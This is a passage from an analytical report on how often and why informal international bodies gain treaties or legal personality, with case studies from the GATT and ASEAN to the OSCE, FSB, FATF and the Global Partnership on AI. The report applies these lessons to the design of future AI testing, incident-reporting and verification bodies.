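About 32 per cent of the informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. The true share for informal bodies is probably higher, because Vabulas and Snidal classify a body as political if it covers security and many other subjects. The high share fits their view that governments choose informal bodies to protect their autonomy and secrets.

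The countries that lead in AI also have long experience of cooperating without treaties. The G7 countries and Russia each belong to between 47 and 59 informal bodies, more than any other state, while two-thirds of all states belong to fewer than 20. The United States took up informal bodies later than the Europeans did, but by about 2000 both it and China were frequent participants.

### What happened to them

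| Position in 2017 | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still purely informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a secretariat but no treaty | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty but no secretariat | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

The 94 bodies that were still purely informal had existed for 19 years on average. Vabulas and Snidal were surprised by how few informal bodies had ended, because such bodies have no staff to defend them. Of the 528 formal organisations created between 1815 and 2015, 178, or 34 per cent, no longer exist. Informal bodies look more durable in this comparison partly because they are generally younger and have had less time to fail, and partly because Vabulas and Snidal count a body as ended only after ten years of inactivity. With a five-year rule, the share of informal bodies counted as ended rises from 13 to 18 per cent.

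These figures mostly support the view that informal bodies stay informal, but they also give some support to the idea of gradual growth. Of the 55 bodies that stopped being purely informal, 36 became more formal and 19 ended. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became an informal one. So informal bodies that change tend to become more formal, but most of those that do gain only a secretariat.

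The 11 bodies took more than 20 years on average to formalise fully. The system of conferences that became the Organization of American States took 122 years, which raises the average considerably. If the average was about 21 years, the other ten took about 11 years on average.

A typical informal body has roughly a 5 per cent chance of gaining a treaty in any one decade, though this estimate is not in the table. The 94 surviving bodies had about 1,790 years of informal life between them. If the other 55 also lasted about 20 years each before they changed or ended, they add 1,100 years. Fifteen treaties in about 2,900 years is one for every 190 years or so of informal life.

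Even the count of 11 may be too high, because Vabulas and Snidal include the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has a secretariat but no binding founding treaty.

### What the count leaves out

Short-lived bodies are the hardest to find. A group of ministers that met three times in the 1930s and left only a few press notices is much less likely than the G7 to be in a modern directory. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their list may favour bodies that are established, large, from developed countries or visible online. If they missed 40 short-lived bodies, counting them would lower the share that gained a treaty from 10 per cent to 8 per cent and make informal bodies look less durable.

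Recording successors as the same body also makes informal bodies look more durable. When one informal group replaces another on the same subject with some of the same members, the two are recorded as one body, as with the G22 of 1998, the G33 of 1999 and the G20. This avoids counting the same project three times, but the end of the G22 is not counted as a failure.

The age of the bodies has the opposite effect, because many were founded in recent decades and some of the 94 may still gain a treaty. If any do, and no existing treaty lapses, the group's final share will be higher than 10 per cent.

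Vabulas and Snidal exclude technical networks because of their members' rank. For the network of AI institutes, this is the most serious omission. Daugirdas and Linos partly fill the gap. They checked how 19 networks described by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter in *A New World Order* (2004), many of them made up of regulators or police, had changed by 2022. Fifteen had gained members. Of the 16 with public information about a secretariat, 12 had set one up or enlarged an existing one.

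That is a much higher rate of change than among the 149, of which 32 had gained a secretariat. But the comparison is uneven because Daugirdas and Linos also count growth in existing secretariats. Slaughter had also picked networks that already mattered to policymakers, and some, such as Interpol, were quite formal by 2004. The results show that successful technical networks often gain staff, but they are weak evidence that such networks gain treaties, since several of the less formal ones acquired features of an international organisation without quite becoming one.

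### Roger and Rowan's larger count

Roger and Rowan classify bodies only by whether their founding instrument is binding, so they count more bodies as informal. Their later paper, *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, covers 260 informal bodies established since 1925, with membership data up to 2010. Informal bodies make up about a third of all operating international organisations in this count.

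The 260 exclude most networks of officials, which often lack clear membership criteria and decision-making rules. Under Roger and Rowan's test, the 21 bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's table that gained only a secretariat would still be informal, so the share of the 149 that formalised would fall from 24 per cent to 10 per cent.

Roger and Rowan record when each body began and ended and which states belonged to it, but not whether it later acquired a treaty, so they do not offer a competing base rate. They do show that informal bodies were only slightly smaller than formal organisations in 2000, with a median of 14 members compared with 16. Vabulas and Snidal report a larger gap, with averages of 24 and 37, partly because a few organisations with nearly universal membership raise the formal average. A network with ten members is therefore not too small to become a treaty organisation.

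They also found that the standard list of formal organisations wrongly includes up to 30 informal ones. If a body on that list began informally and gained a treaty later, a researcher relying on the list would think it had always been formal.

### From the GATT to the World Trade Organization

The GATT was legally binding from the start, so it is a case of a treaty gaining an organisation. After the Second World War, more than 50 countries negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization. A smaller group wanted to cut tariffs sooner. Twenty-three countries signed the GATT on 30 October 1947, with 45,000 tariff concessions affecting about a fifth of world trade, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*. They applied it provisionally from January 1948 and expected the International Trade Organization to take it over.

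Negotiators finished the charter of the International Trade Organization in Havana in March 1948, but it never came into force. By the end of 1950, the Truman administration had stopped seeking approval from Congress, chiefly because of opposition at home, according to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*.

The GATT's members had to improvise its institutions. McRae (2021) explains in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that the text set up none because its drafters had expected the planned trade organisation to provide them. The members used the "interim" secretariat intended for that organisation and created a council that the text does not mention. Membership grew from 23 to 128.

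By the 1980s the agreement no longer covered enough of world trade. It did not apply to services, its rules on farm goods had large loopholes, and members worried about how it settled disputes. In the 1970s they had tried to deal with some trade barriers through separate voluntary codes, but the countries that joined these codes were mainly industrialised.

The decisive step was the Uruguay Round, a set of negotiations that began in 1986. It combined many subjects in one package, so a government that lost on farm subsidies, for example, could gain on something else. On 15 April 1994, governments signed the agreement that created the WTO, according to the encyclopaedia article *History of the World Trade Organization*. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1995.

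The 46 years between the GATT's provisional application and the new treaty are a poor guide to how long an informal body needs to become a treaty organisation. The GATT's members could do without a proper organisation for decades because they already had much of what one would have given them, including binding rules, staff and a procedure for disputes.

### From the Shanghai Five to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization

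The Shanghai Five began in April 1996, when China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed on military confidence-building measures in the areas along China's borders with the other four. A year later they agreed to reduce their forces there. Neither agreement set up an organisation, but the five presidents kept meeting every year.

On 15 June 2001 the presidents of China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan declared the creation of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The same day they signed a convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism, which gave the group work to do between summits. They signed a charter in St Petersburg on 7 June 2002. RFE/RL (2002) reported that the charter turned the group into a full international organisation with a permanent secretariat in Beijing.

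The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (2002) charter gives the organisation most of what an informal body lacks, including legal personality, a budget with agreed national contributions, and staff who may not take instructions from any government. But the members gave up very little control. They take decisions by consensus, carry them out under their own national procedures, and can stay out of projects they dislike.

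The charter entered into force on 19 September 2003, about a month after Kazakhstan became the fourth of the six signatories to ratify it. The organisation formally launched its anti-terrorism agency in June 2004, according to a timeline in China Daily (2010).

This is the fastest of the four changes, and it happened in a field where governments usually prefer informality. The six governments adopted a charter despite their differences, including old border disputes, and found that they could have a treaty and staff without letting anyone outvote them. Vabulas and Snidal cite the Shanghai Five as an example of the preference for informality, arguing that informality suits the group because these differences prevent deeper commitments.

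### ASEAN's forty years

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) with a short declaration in August 1967. Daugirdas and Linos describe its early form as a deliberate rejection of the usual kind of international organisation. The members set up a secretariat in Jakarta in 1976, but ASEAN had no charter for another three decades.

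In December 2005, ASEAN's leaders decided to write a charter. By then ASEAN had ten members and plans for a closer regional community. The leaders signed the charter in Singapore on 20 November 2007.

Article 3 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) gives ASEAN legal personality. Other chapters cover its organs, immunities, finances and dispute settlement. *ASEAN Charter* (2021), by Cambodia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists further changes, including new bodies, a larger role for the secretary-general and two deputies recruited through open competition. The ministry presents the charter as a legal foundation for the planned ASEAN community and a way to hold members to their commitments.

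All ten ASEAN members had to ratify the charter before it could take effect. Singapore ratified it first, on 7 January 2008, and Thailand last, on 15 November, according to an ASEAN fact sheet (2010). The charter entered into force a month later. A lower threshold could have left some members outside the new legal framework of an association they already belonged to.

ASEAN's history fits the gradual view better than the other cases do. The members began with a declaration, added staff after nine years and adopted a charter much later. The history also shows that it is hard to predict from one step when the next will come. In 1976, when the staff were added, a supporter of formalisation could reasonably have expected a charter by the 1980s.

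### From a union of tourist offices to a UN agency

The International Union of Official Travel Organisations is the closest of the four to a technical network. National tourism bodies decided to create it at a congress in London in 1946, to replace a union from 1934. It was non-governmental and at its peak had 109 national tourist organisations as full members and 88 associates from the public and private sectors, according to China Daily's *World Tourism Organization* (2006), which reprints the organisation's own history. Like today's AI institutes, the full members were specialist bodies that had official roles but could not make treaty commitments for their states.

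As tourism grew, governments became more involved in it, and the union wanted to become an intergovernmental organisation. In the mid-1960s its executive council set up a working group to study a change of legal status, according to UNWTO, which the union later became. The union's general assembly took up the idea in Tokyo in 1967.

But the union needed states' help to become an organisation of states. In May 1969 a conference of governments in Sofia backed an intergovernmental body and adopted guidelines for one. According to the United Nations' *Development of Tourism* (1969), the UN's Economic and Social Council then asked the Secretary-General to study the legal and financial consequences. The UN General Assembly also pressed for the new body. In September 1970 a special assembly of the union in Mexico City adopted statutes for a World Tourism Organization.

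Lawyers disagreed about how states would become members. *The World Tourism Organisation* (1971), a legal article on the change, describes a draft under which a state's vote for the statutes would also have counted as accepting them, unless the state said it did not want to be bound immediately. Canada objected that this reversed normal treaty practice and wanted each state to confirm separately that it agreed to be bound.

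Under the final rule, the statutes would take effect 120 days after they had been formally approved by 51 states whose tourist organisations were full members of the union. Mexico approved them in November 1970, but the 51st approval did not come until about September 1974. The statutes entered into force on 2 January 1975. Article 1 of the World Tourism Organization (1970) statutes describes the new body as "resulting from the transformation of" the old union. Robert Lonati, the union's secretary-general, became the new organisation's first secretary-general. The organisation became a specialised agency of the UN in 2003.

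The case shows that a network of specialist bodies can lead its members' governments into a treaty. It also shows how slowly governments may act when nobody objects strongly, since tourism statistics and travel formalities rarely seem urgent. The AI network is less established than the union, which had its own headquarters and secretary-general long before it asked for a new status. AI evaluation also involves commercial and military secrets that tourist offices did not have to protect.

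### How long the changes took

| Change | Start | Treaty signed or adopted | In force | Start to treaty | Treaty to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT to WTO | January 1948 | 15 April 1994 | 1 January 1995 | 46 years | 8½ months |
| Shanghai Five to Shanghai Cooperation Organization | April 1996 | 7 June 2002 | 19 September 2003 | 6 years | 15 months |
| ASEAN declaration to charter | August 1967 | 20 November 2007 | 15 December 2008 | 40 years | 13 months |
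| Travel union to World Tourism Organization | 1946 | September 1970 | 2 January 1975 | 24 years | 4 years 3 months |

The four cases differ too much for an average to be useful, and all four bodies became treaty organisations. Only ASEAN and the Shanghai Five began as informal intergovernmental bodies, the kind relevant to AI, since the GATT was a treaty and the travel union was a non-governmental organisation.

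For most of the time before each treaty, governments were not seriously negotiating to create an organisation. The Shanghai presidents went from their 2001 declaration to a charter in less than a year, and ASEAN's leaders took about two years after they had decided to write one. The travel union took three years from its Tokyo assembly to its new statutes. The Uruguay Round lasted seven and a half years, but it also dealt with most of world trade policy. The time governments wait before they decide to start varies most, so a long informal period is weak evidence that the drafting will be slow.

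### What the base rate can say about AI

Judging only by the historical record, the AI summits, which leaders and ministers attend, have about a 5 per cent chance of gaining a founding treaty within ten years. A secretariat is more likely, since 32 of the 149 bodies in that record gained one.

The chance that at least one AI body will formalise is higher than the chance that any particular one will. Suppose the summits, the G7 process, the network of institutes and a group formed around the Paris declaration each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a treaty organisation within a decade. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. But they are not independent, because many governments belong to several of these groups. If the United States opposed all formal AI bodies, it could hold back all four, while a serious AI accident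 could make several governments change their minds at once.

The 5 per cent figure for the network of institutes is little more than a guess, because nobody has counted how often comparable technical networks gain treaties. The evidence from Daugirdas and Linos makes a small secretariat seem quite likely if the network keeps growing. The network was only two years old in late 2026, and even the Shanghai Five took six years to gain a treaty, so the lack of one so far is almost no evidence about the network's future.

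History may also be a poor guide to timing. Most of the 149 bodies dealt with problems that changed over decades, while AI models' abilities can change greatly within a year. That could make governments act sooner, or make them less willing to make commitments. The base rate cannot show which, because it averages over bodies with very different problems and members. The reasons individual bodies became treaty organisations are a better guide.

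The 5 per cent figure also excludes treaty organisations that governments create from scratch. China's AI organisation in Shanghai, for example, would not count as a success. The probability that there will be a formal AI body of any kind is much higher.

### What better data would settle

Researchers could estimate the chance of formalisation at each age, and compare security bodies with economic ones, without collecting new data. Vabulas and Snidal's dataset already includes each body's subject, its starting year and the years in which it gained a secretariat or treaty. The results would show whether the Shanghai Five was a rare exception, and whether a body that has stayed informal for 20 years is less likely to formalise than a new one.

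Other questions need a wider list. To build one, researchers could search old editions of the *Yearbook* for bodies that have since disappeared, and follow technical networks from their first meetings, whether or not they became well known. They could also record a written mandate, a budget and legal personality separately, so that a body with staff but no treaty would count as neither a complete success nor a failure.

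The most useful information missing from the dataset is how many of the 94 informal bodies discussed a treaty without adopting one. If hardly any did, that would support the view that governments are content with informality. If many tried and a few members or a legislature stopped them, the low base rate would mostly reflect obstacles to ratification, and a change of government in one important country could matter more than another decade of meetings.

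## Bodies that gained powers without a treaty

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has no founding treaty, despite decades of discussion about adopting one. It has 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia. It employs its own staff, spends more than €100 million a year and sends missions abroad. Governments may therefore not need a treaty to make an AI body useful.

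Other bodies have found different substitutes for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board became an association under Swiss law, the Financial Action Task Force enforces its standards through peer review and public lists, and the Global Partnership on AI merged into an existing treaty organisation.

### The European security organisation

The OSCE began as a conference. In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a set of political commitments on security and cooperation. US President Gerald Ford said that it was "neither a treaty nor is it legally binding on any participating state". Both sides in the Cold War wanted to avoid a legally binding text, as Simonet and Lüber explain in *The OSCE and Its Legal Status*. Western governments did not want to seem to recognise the division of Europe, and Eastern governments did not want legal duties on humanitarian matters.

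After 1990 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe acquired a secretariat, a conflict prevention centre and field missions. In 1994 the participating states accepted an American proposal to call it an organisation, but their decision explicitly left its legal status unchanged, according to the OSCE's *Status under international law*.

Every attempt to go further has failed, although the main objector has changed. In 1992 several members of the European Community, led by France, proposed a treaty. Legal experts who studied the idea a year later found that a treaty requiring every state's ratification would probably never take effect, and that one taking effect without some states would split the membership. The United States preferred to leave the matter to national law. Ministers meeting in Rome in December 1993 agreed to this approach and asked each state to give the organisation's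 institutions legal capacity and immunities under its own law. Only about a quarter of the states did so.

In 2000 a large majority supported a convention, but the United States rejected it. Simonet and Lüber cite the scholar Victor-Yves Ghebali, who thought the lack of legal status suited the American executive because it let the executive work in the organisation without going through Congress. Lipson made the same point about informal agreements in general.

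The United States softened its position in 2002, and since 2006 it has supported a convention on privileges and immunities. In September 2007 Russia and six allies proposed a charter setting out the organisation's goals and main bodies, and refused to accept the convention without it. The United States opposed a charter because it wanted to keep the organisation flexible. In October, negotiators agreed on a convention of 25 articles but attached three footnotes that made it depend on a charter. Ministers meeting in Madrid the following month did not adopt the convention.

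The draft convention needed ratification by only two-thirds of the states, but adopting the text required consensus, so one government could stop it before any parliament voted. In 2012 Ireland suggested raising the ratification threshold so that the states that wanted a charter could drop their footnotes and still block the convention by not ratifying it. In 2015 the secretary general offered each state a separate bilateral arrangement, but Russia replied that legal personality had to come from a collective agreement. A working group kept meeting until 2022 without a result.

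Völkerrechtsblog's *Legal personality for the OSCE* blames the OSCE's lack of a treaty on wider tensions between Russia and the West. It notes that the American and Russian proposals were fairly close in content, so poor drafting was not the main problem. By 2008 nearly every delegation accepted in principle that the organisation needed legal personality. An AI body could likewise stay without a treaty for decades even if all its members thought it needed one.

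### What the missing status costs

When the OSCE bought a car for its first long-term field missions in 1992, the dealer would accept only cash. The organisation's first secretary general, Wilhelm Höynck, told this story alongside *Making a credible case for a legal personality for the OSCE*, an article by its former senior legal adviser (Brander, 2009). Within weeks of starting the job in 2004, Brander had to deal with a bank that would not open an account without proof that the OSCE was a legal entity. A host country also threatened to arrest an OSCE official in a dispute over a court summons, because it did not accept that he had immunity.

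Estimates put the direct loss at €1.5 million to €2 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the budget at the time, which is small enough for ministers to ignore. Employees face a larger risk. Someone who signs a contract or letter of appointment might be sued personally, and local staff have gone to jail for doing their work. Customs officers and police have sometimes seized the organisation's vehicles or documents.

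The legal protection of OSCE staff varies by country. Völkerrechtsblog's *Legalization of the OSCE* counts 30 states that have given the organisation no such protection and 17 that protect only parts of it. The United Kingdom needed an act of parliament in 2005 to bring the OSCE within its law on international organisations, according to *Section 4 The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe*, an official note on the act.

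Austria, which hosts the OSCE's headquarters, is much more generous. The Austrian Parliament's *Agreement between the Republic of Austria and the OSCE* exempts the organisation from tax, protects it from most lawsuits and bars Austrian officials from its offices unless the secretary general consents. When the two sides signed it in June 2017, the OSCE (2017) called it a technical change because an Austrian law already provided much the same treatment.

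The OSCE's mission to Ukraine shows how quickly an informal body can act and how weak its legal position can be. On 21 March 2014 the participating states agreed to send monitors, and an advance team arrived the next day. For three weeks the mission had no formal legal capacity, so it had no right to open bank accounts, sign contracts or import vehicles. The monitors had no formal immunity for twelve weeks, until an agreement with Ukraine took effect. The mission went on to verify a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, and from 2015 it was allowed up to 1,000 monitors. A body without a founding treaty can therefore carry out large-scale verification if the country concerned wants it there.

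A host country can also withdraw its consent. In 2015 Azerbaijan ended its agreement with the OSCE with immediate effect and gave the organisation one month to close its office there.

It is less certain that a convention would have protected the three OSCE employees whom pro-Russian forces detained in eastern Ukraine in April 2022. They were carrying documents confirming their immunity, according to SHR Monitor, and were still in custody in 2026. A convention would have given the OSCE a clearer legal claim, but their captors ignored the immunity the three already had.

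A treaty would not end the OSCE's arguments about money either. All 57 states have to agree on the budget, and *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) treats the result as a financial crisis. On 27 November 2026 the states reached consensus on a budget for 2027 (OSCE, 2026). It is €123.2 million, only 0.1 per cent more than in 2026. Russia's envoy said that his government joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its objections (Mamrov, 2026, *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*). The Shanghai Cooperation Organization has a charter and also decides by consensus, so a founding treaty would not by itself remove a member's power to block spending.

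The participating states did write a treaty when they wanted binding judgments. In the 1990s they created a Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva through a convention that binds only the states that joined it.

### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) obtained legal personality at a single meeting. In 1999, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 set up its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, to bring together national authorities and the committees that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 countries replaced the Forum with the FSB, which had more members and a broader mandate.

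The FSB had a charter and a secretariat from the start, but it could not sign a contract in its own name. In June 2012 the G20 leaders endorsed an amended charter at their summit in Los Cabos, Mexico. They and the board could then have sought a treaty, but according to the FSB (2020) they chose a "gradual approach" to building up the institution, beginning with legal personality under Swiss law. The board established itself as a non-profit association in Basel on 28 January 2013.

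Swiss law makes it easy for a body to gain legal personality without a treaty. The Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) grants it to a non-commercial association, such as a sports club, as soon as the association's written articles show that it intends to exist as a corporate body. The articles must state its purpose, resources and organisation. No government has to ratify anything. The OSCE's members could not agree on legal personality in thirty years, partly because they wanted, or feared, recognition under international law. The FSB settled for legal personality under Swiss law.

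The FSB (2013) explained the change by its need for an enduring organisational footing, stronger governance and more financial autonomy, all of which a Swiss association could provide. It also called the approach "gradual", which left open the possibility of a treaty. More than a decade later, the board still has no treaty, which suggests that becoming an association removed much of the pressure for one.

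The FSB's articles of association (2013) give another clue to why a treaty had little appeal. Under them, the FSB's policy decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, and members can opt out of any activity incompatible with their own laws or policies. Many members are central banks and regulators with duties under national law, which a binding treaty could have conflicted with. A treaty would also have brought in the legislators and diplomats whom, according to Roger, independent agencies prefer to keep out.

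Non-binding decisions have still changed how banks operate. The FSB and the Basel Committee agreed on tougher standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) lists these standards as extra capital, closer supervision and plans for winding down a failed bank. National regulators put the standards into their own rules, and a bank that breaks them answers to its national regulator, not the FSB.

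The FSB is an association under national law, but it also depends on an older institution, the Bank for International Settlements. This organisation of central banks hosts the FSB at its offices in Basel and provides most of its money.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has less legal standing than the FSB but much more power over governments. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and in 1990 it published forty recommendations for countries. It later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards, most of them through regional bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Group.

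For thirty years, members of the Financial Action Task Force had to keep renewing its mandate. In 2017 the G20 supported work on turning the task force into a legal person. In April 2019 the members' ministers made a smaller change by adopting an open-ended mandate. The task force is now permanent, but it still has no treaty or legal personality of its own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), itself a treaty organisation, houses the task force's secretariat in Paris.

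The task force gets its influence from a cycle of peer reviews. Experts from other countries first compare a country's laws with the forty recommendations. They then visit, usually for about two weeks, and question ministries, police and banks about whether the laws work in practice. A country with an excellent law on seizing criminal assets can still get a poor rating if it never uses it. All the members discuss the report before the task force publishes it.

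A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to fix them. If it makes too little progress, the task force can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agree on an action plan with it. The country leaves the list after completing the plan and passing another visit. The task force puts the highest-risk countries on a "black list" and asks its members to require extra checks or impose countermeasures against them.

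Neither list is legally binding on a bank. But a bank in a small country needs accounts at large foreign banks to send dollars or euros abroad. If its country is listed, the foreign banks may ask for more documents, charge more or close the accounts, because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. The pressure therefore comes from binding national laws in the countries with the biggest financial centres.

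Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP on average. The effect of the listing is hard to separate from that of the problems that led to it, and it varies widely between countries, but even a much smaller loss would matter to a finance minister.

Listing can also push a large country to change its laws. In 2000 the task force named 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein. Russia passed new laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. But North Korea has been on the black list for years, and it had little to lose because it was already cut off from most international banking.

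The most powerful members face less pressure. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the rules for identifying a company's real owners, but the task force did not list it, partly because it had good marks in other areas. Banks around the world could also hardly have treated the country that issues the dollar as a risky place to do business.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) names the FATF, the FSB, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as possible models for AI. All four set standards and help countries apply them consistently, but only the IAEA and the aviation body have founding treaties. Microsoft would have to follow any AI standards, so it has a commercial interest in which model is chosen. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a body can do this work with or without a founding treaty.

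### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI is the only intergovernmental AI body that has moved from an informal arrangement into a treaty organisation. It had money problems and a confused purpose, and it eventually gave up its separate existence.

Canada first proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. France joined the effort, and by the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz every G7 member except the United States supported it. The Americans joined in 2020, partly to shape the body and build a coalition that excluded China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). They insisted on a new name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, and they wanted the OECD to host the new body. The resulting Global Partnership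 on AI began with 15 members and had 29 four years later.

Canada and France kept control of most of the work. Research centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert groups, and the OECD provided a small secretariat. Other members had little influence over the work and little reason to feel responsible for it.

The same design made it hard to raise money. A government can pay dues to an international organisation fairly easily, but it can rarely give money to a centre that belongs to another government. The founders had also attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff left frequently because funding was uncertain. Brookings concludes that a new AI body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. This is a small amount for governments, but more than the partnership's members had been led to expect.

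Governments and experts also disagreed about what the partnership was for. Many experts expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments had always insisted that officials at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission should handle policy, and that the partnership should only produce practical tools. Experts became frustrated, and the partnership produced little that governments could use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts wrote a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a method for tracking AI incidents.

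In July 2024 the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with its own work on AI. The partnership kept its name, but its members now sit with the OECD's working party on AI governance, and its experts joined the OECD's network. The combined group has 44 countries. It can fund permanent work from the OECD's regular dues and individual projects from voluntary contributions.

Brookings expected the merger to solve all three problems, but it said so only two months after the announcement. The financial argument is the most convincing, because the OECD already had a working system for collecting dues. The merger gave the partnership no new authority over companies or governments. Countries outside the OECD must also rely on an organisation whose budget and broader priorities they do not control.

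### How far each body formalised

The four bodies have all gone further than an annual meeting, but they took different steps and met different objections.

| Body | Staff and money | Legal personality | Pressure on members | Step refused, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | Own secretariat and missions; states agree the budget by consensus | Only where national law or a bilateral agreement grants it | Political | A convention, by the United States until 2006 and then by Russia and its allies; a charter, by the United States |
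| FSB | Small secretariat; the Bank for International Settlements is its host | Swiss association since 2013 | Peer review and national regulators | A treaty, which the G20 and the board put off in 2012 |
| FATF | Secretariat at the OECD; members contribute | None of its own | Peer review, public lists and banks | Legal personality, which ministers left out of the 2019 mandate |
| Global Partnership on AI | OECD secretariat and two national centres; voluntary funds until 2024 | Only the OECD's | Very little | A policy role for its experts, by the United States and large European governments |

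Among these bodies, legal form has little to do with influence. The FATF can damage a country's economy even though it has no legal personality. The OSCE has far more staff than the FATF but struggles to get its own budget approved.

### What could work for AI

Joint testing is the easiest task to organise without a treaty. Governments could set up an association under Swiss or similar law that could hire staff and sign contracts with AI developers for access to their models. Its members could agree on test methods, and each government could then require developers to use them. The FSB's standards for large banks became national rules in the same way. Members could start within months if they had already agreed on funding and a mandate, both of which the Global Partnership on AI lacked.

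An association can also include members other than governments. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law. It has an independent secretariat, and its board includes non-governmental members (Reinsberg and Westerwinter, 2019, *The global governance of international development*). An AI body could give developers or independent scientists a formal role in the same way. Developers would then help govern the body that tests them, so governments would need to keep them out of decisions about their own models.

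Incident reporting fits a host organisation better. A government or company that reports a dangerous failure wants to know that someone will still be maintaining the database in five years, and the OECD already has staff who define and track AI incidents. Governments could make reporting compulsory through national law, as they do for banks under the FATF's recommendations. Banks must report suspicious transactions to a national unit, which can share information with its counterparts abroad. AI developers could report to a national institute in the same way, and the host would only need to keep the format consistent and publish what is safe to publish.

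The choice of host affects which countries take part. China belongs to the FSB and the FATF but not to the OECD, so an incident system hosted by the OECD might leave out the country with the second-largest share of AI computing power. A UN agency would include almost every country, but members might hesitate to send it sensitive reports.

Peer review could cover part of verification. Foreign experts could check whether a country has a law on frontier AI, whether its institute gets access to models before release, and whether anyone enforces the rules. As in peer reviews of money-laundering controls, they could distinguish a law on paper from one that works. They would assess the national regulator rather than test each model, which would be much cheaper and less intrusive.

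Public listing is harder to copy, because it depends on a reaction from people outside the government. For AI, these might be investors, insurers, cloud companies or chip suppliers. A small country that hosts foreign data centres and oversees them badly might lose business if it were listed. But the leading AI countries are in the same position as the United States in banking, since others depend on their models and chips. If a committee gave American regulation a poor mark, customers could not easily stop using American AI.

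Stauffacher proposes a similar division of work, with voluntary cooperation on test methods and incident formats, and a binding agreement only for extreme risks such as losing control of the most advanced systems. He cites the standards for the largest banks as a precedent for the binding agreement. They are a good precedent for concentrating on a few dangerous cases, but not for binding states, because the Financial Stability Board's decisions are not binding.

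### Where non-treaty powers run out

**Inspection on foreign soil.** Peer reviewers and OSCE monitors enter a country with its government's consent. Consent is enough when the government benefits from the visit, as Ukraine did when monitors recorded ceasefire violations. It is also enough for checking private developers if national law requires them to admit foreign evaluators. It fails when the government itself has something to hide, because the government can change that law or exempt its military laboratories. Inspecting such a government requires a right of entry agreed in advance, usually by treaty.

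Only a state can give an inspector immunity from its own courts and police, so a headquarters agreement with Austria or Switzerland does not protect an inspector carrying test results through an airport in a third country. A body set up under national law can obtain immunities later, as the Global Fund did, but it has to persuade each government separately. Most OSCE states did not grant the OSCE immunities even after agreeing that they should. An existing treaty organisation could employ the inspectors itself, so that they could rely on whatever immunities it already has. It would then be answerable for their mistakes and would probably want a say in where they went.

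A single willing host state can do more to keep model data secure, because the data can stay in one place. Austria's agreement with the OSCE protects the organisation's archives from seizure and its communications from interception, and similar terms could cover stored test results. Without such an agreement, an ordinary association would have to obey a local court that ordered it to hand over a developer's files.

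Developers might not welcome full immunity, though. Under the Austrian agreement, people can sue the OSCE over a car accident, but the OSCE has to waive its immunity before they can bring most other claims. A company whose confidential model leaked from an immune body might have no court in which to seek compensation. Governments could deal with this without a treaty by requiring the body's contracts to include arbitration and insurance.

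They could also reduce the danger by giving the body less to protect. Tests could run on the developer's own computers or at a national institute, and the international staff could receive only the results. This would not be enough if verification required the staff to hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which anyone could copy and run. A rival government would then have to trust the host state's police, courts and intelligence services, and no headquarters agreement can reliably keep the intelligence services out.

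## What has set off the change from informal to formal

Informal bodies can last for decades without a treaty, so something usually has to change before governments negotiate one. The case histories suggest five possible causes, and each would produce a different pattern.

- A crisis can make it too costly to do nothing. If crises are the main cause, treaties should follow soon after disasters, and bodies in quiet fields should stay informal.
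- A body may take on a task that needs legal authority, either because members have to rely on each other's promises or because its staff need powers of their own. It should then formalise with or without a crisis.
- Power may shift among the members. A body should formalise when a government that opposed a treaty loses influence or changes its mind.
- The membership may grow. Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal bodies are worse at coordinating many members because they have no staff. Only 4 per cent of them have more than 100 members, compared with 13 per cent of formal organisations. Bodies should therefore formalise as they get bigger.
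- A rival body may appear. Members should then formalise soon afterwards, to avoid losing influence to it.

A change from informal to formal can have several causes at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a good case for separating them, because governments created it quickly and its official history records their reasons.

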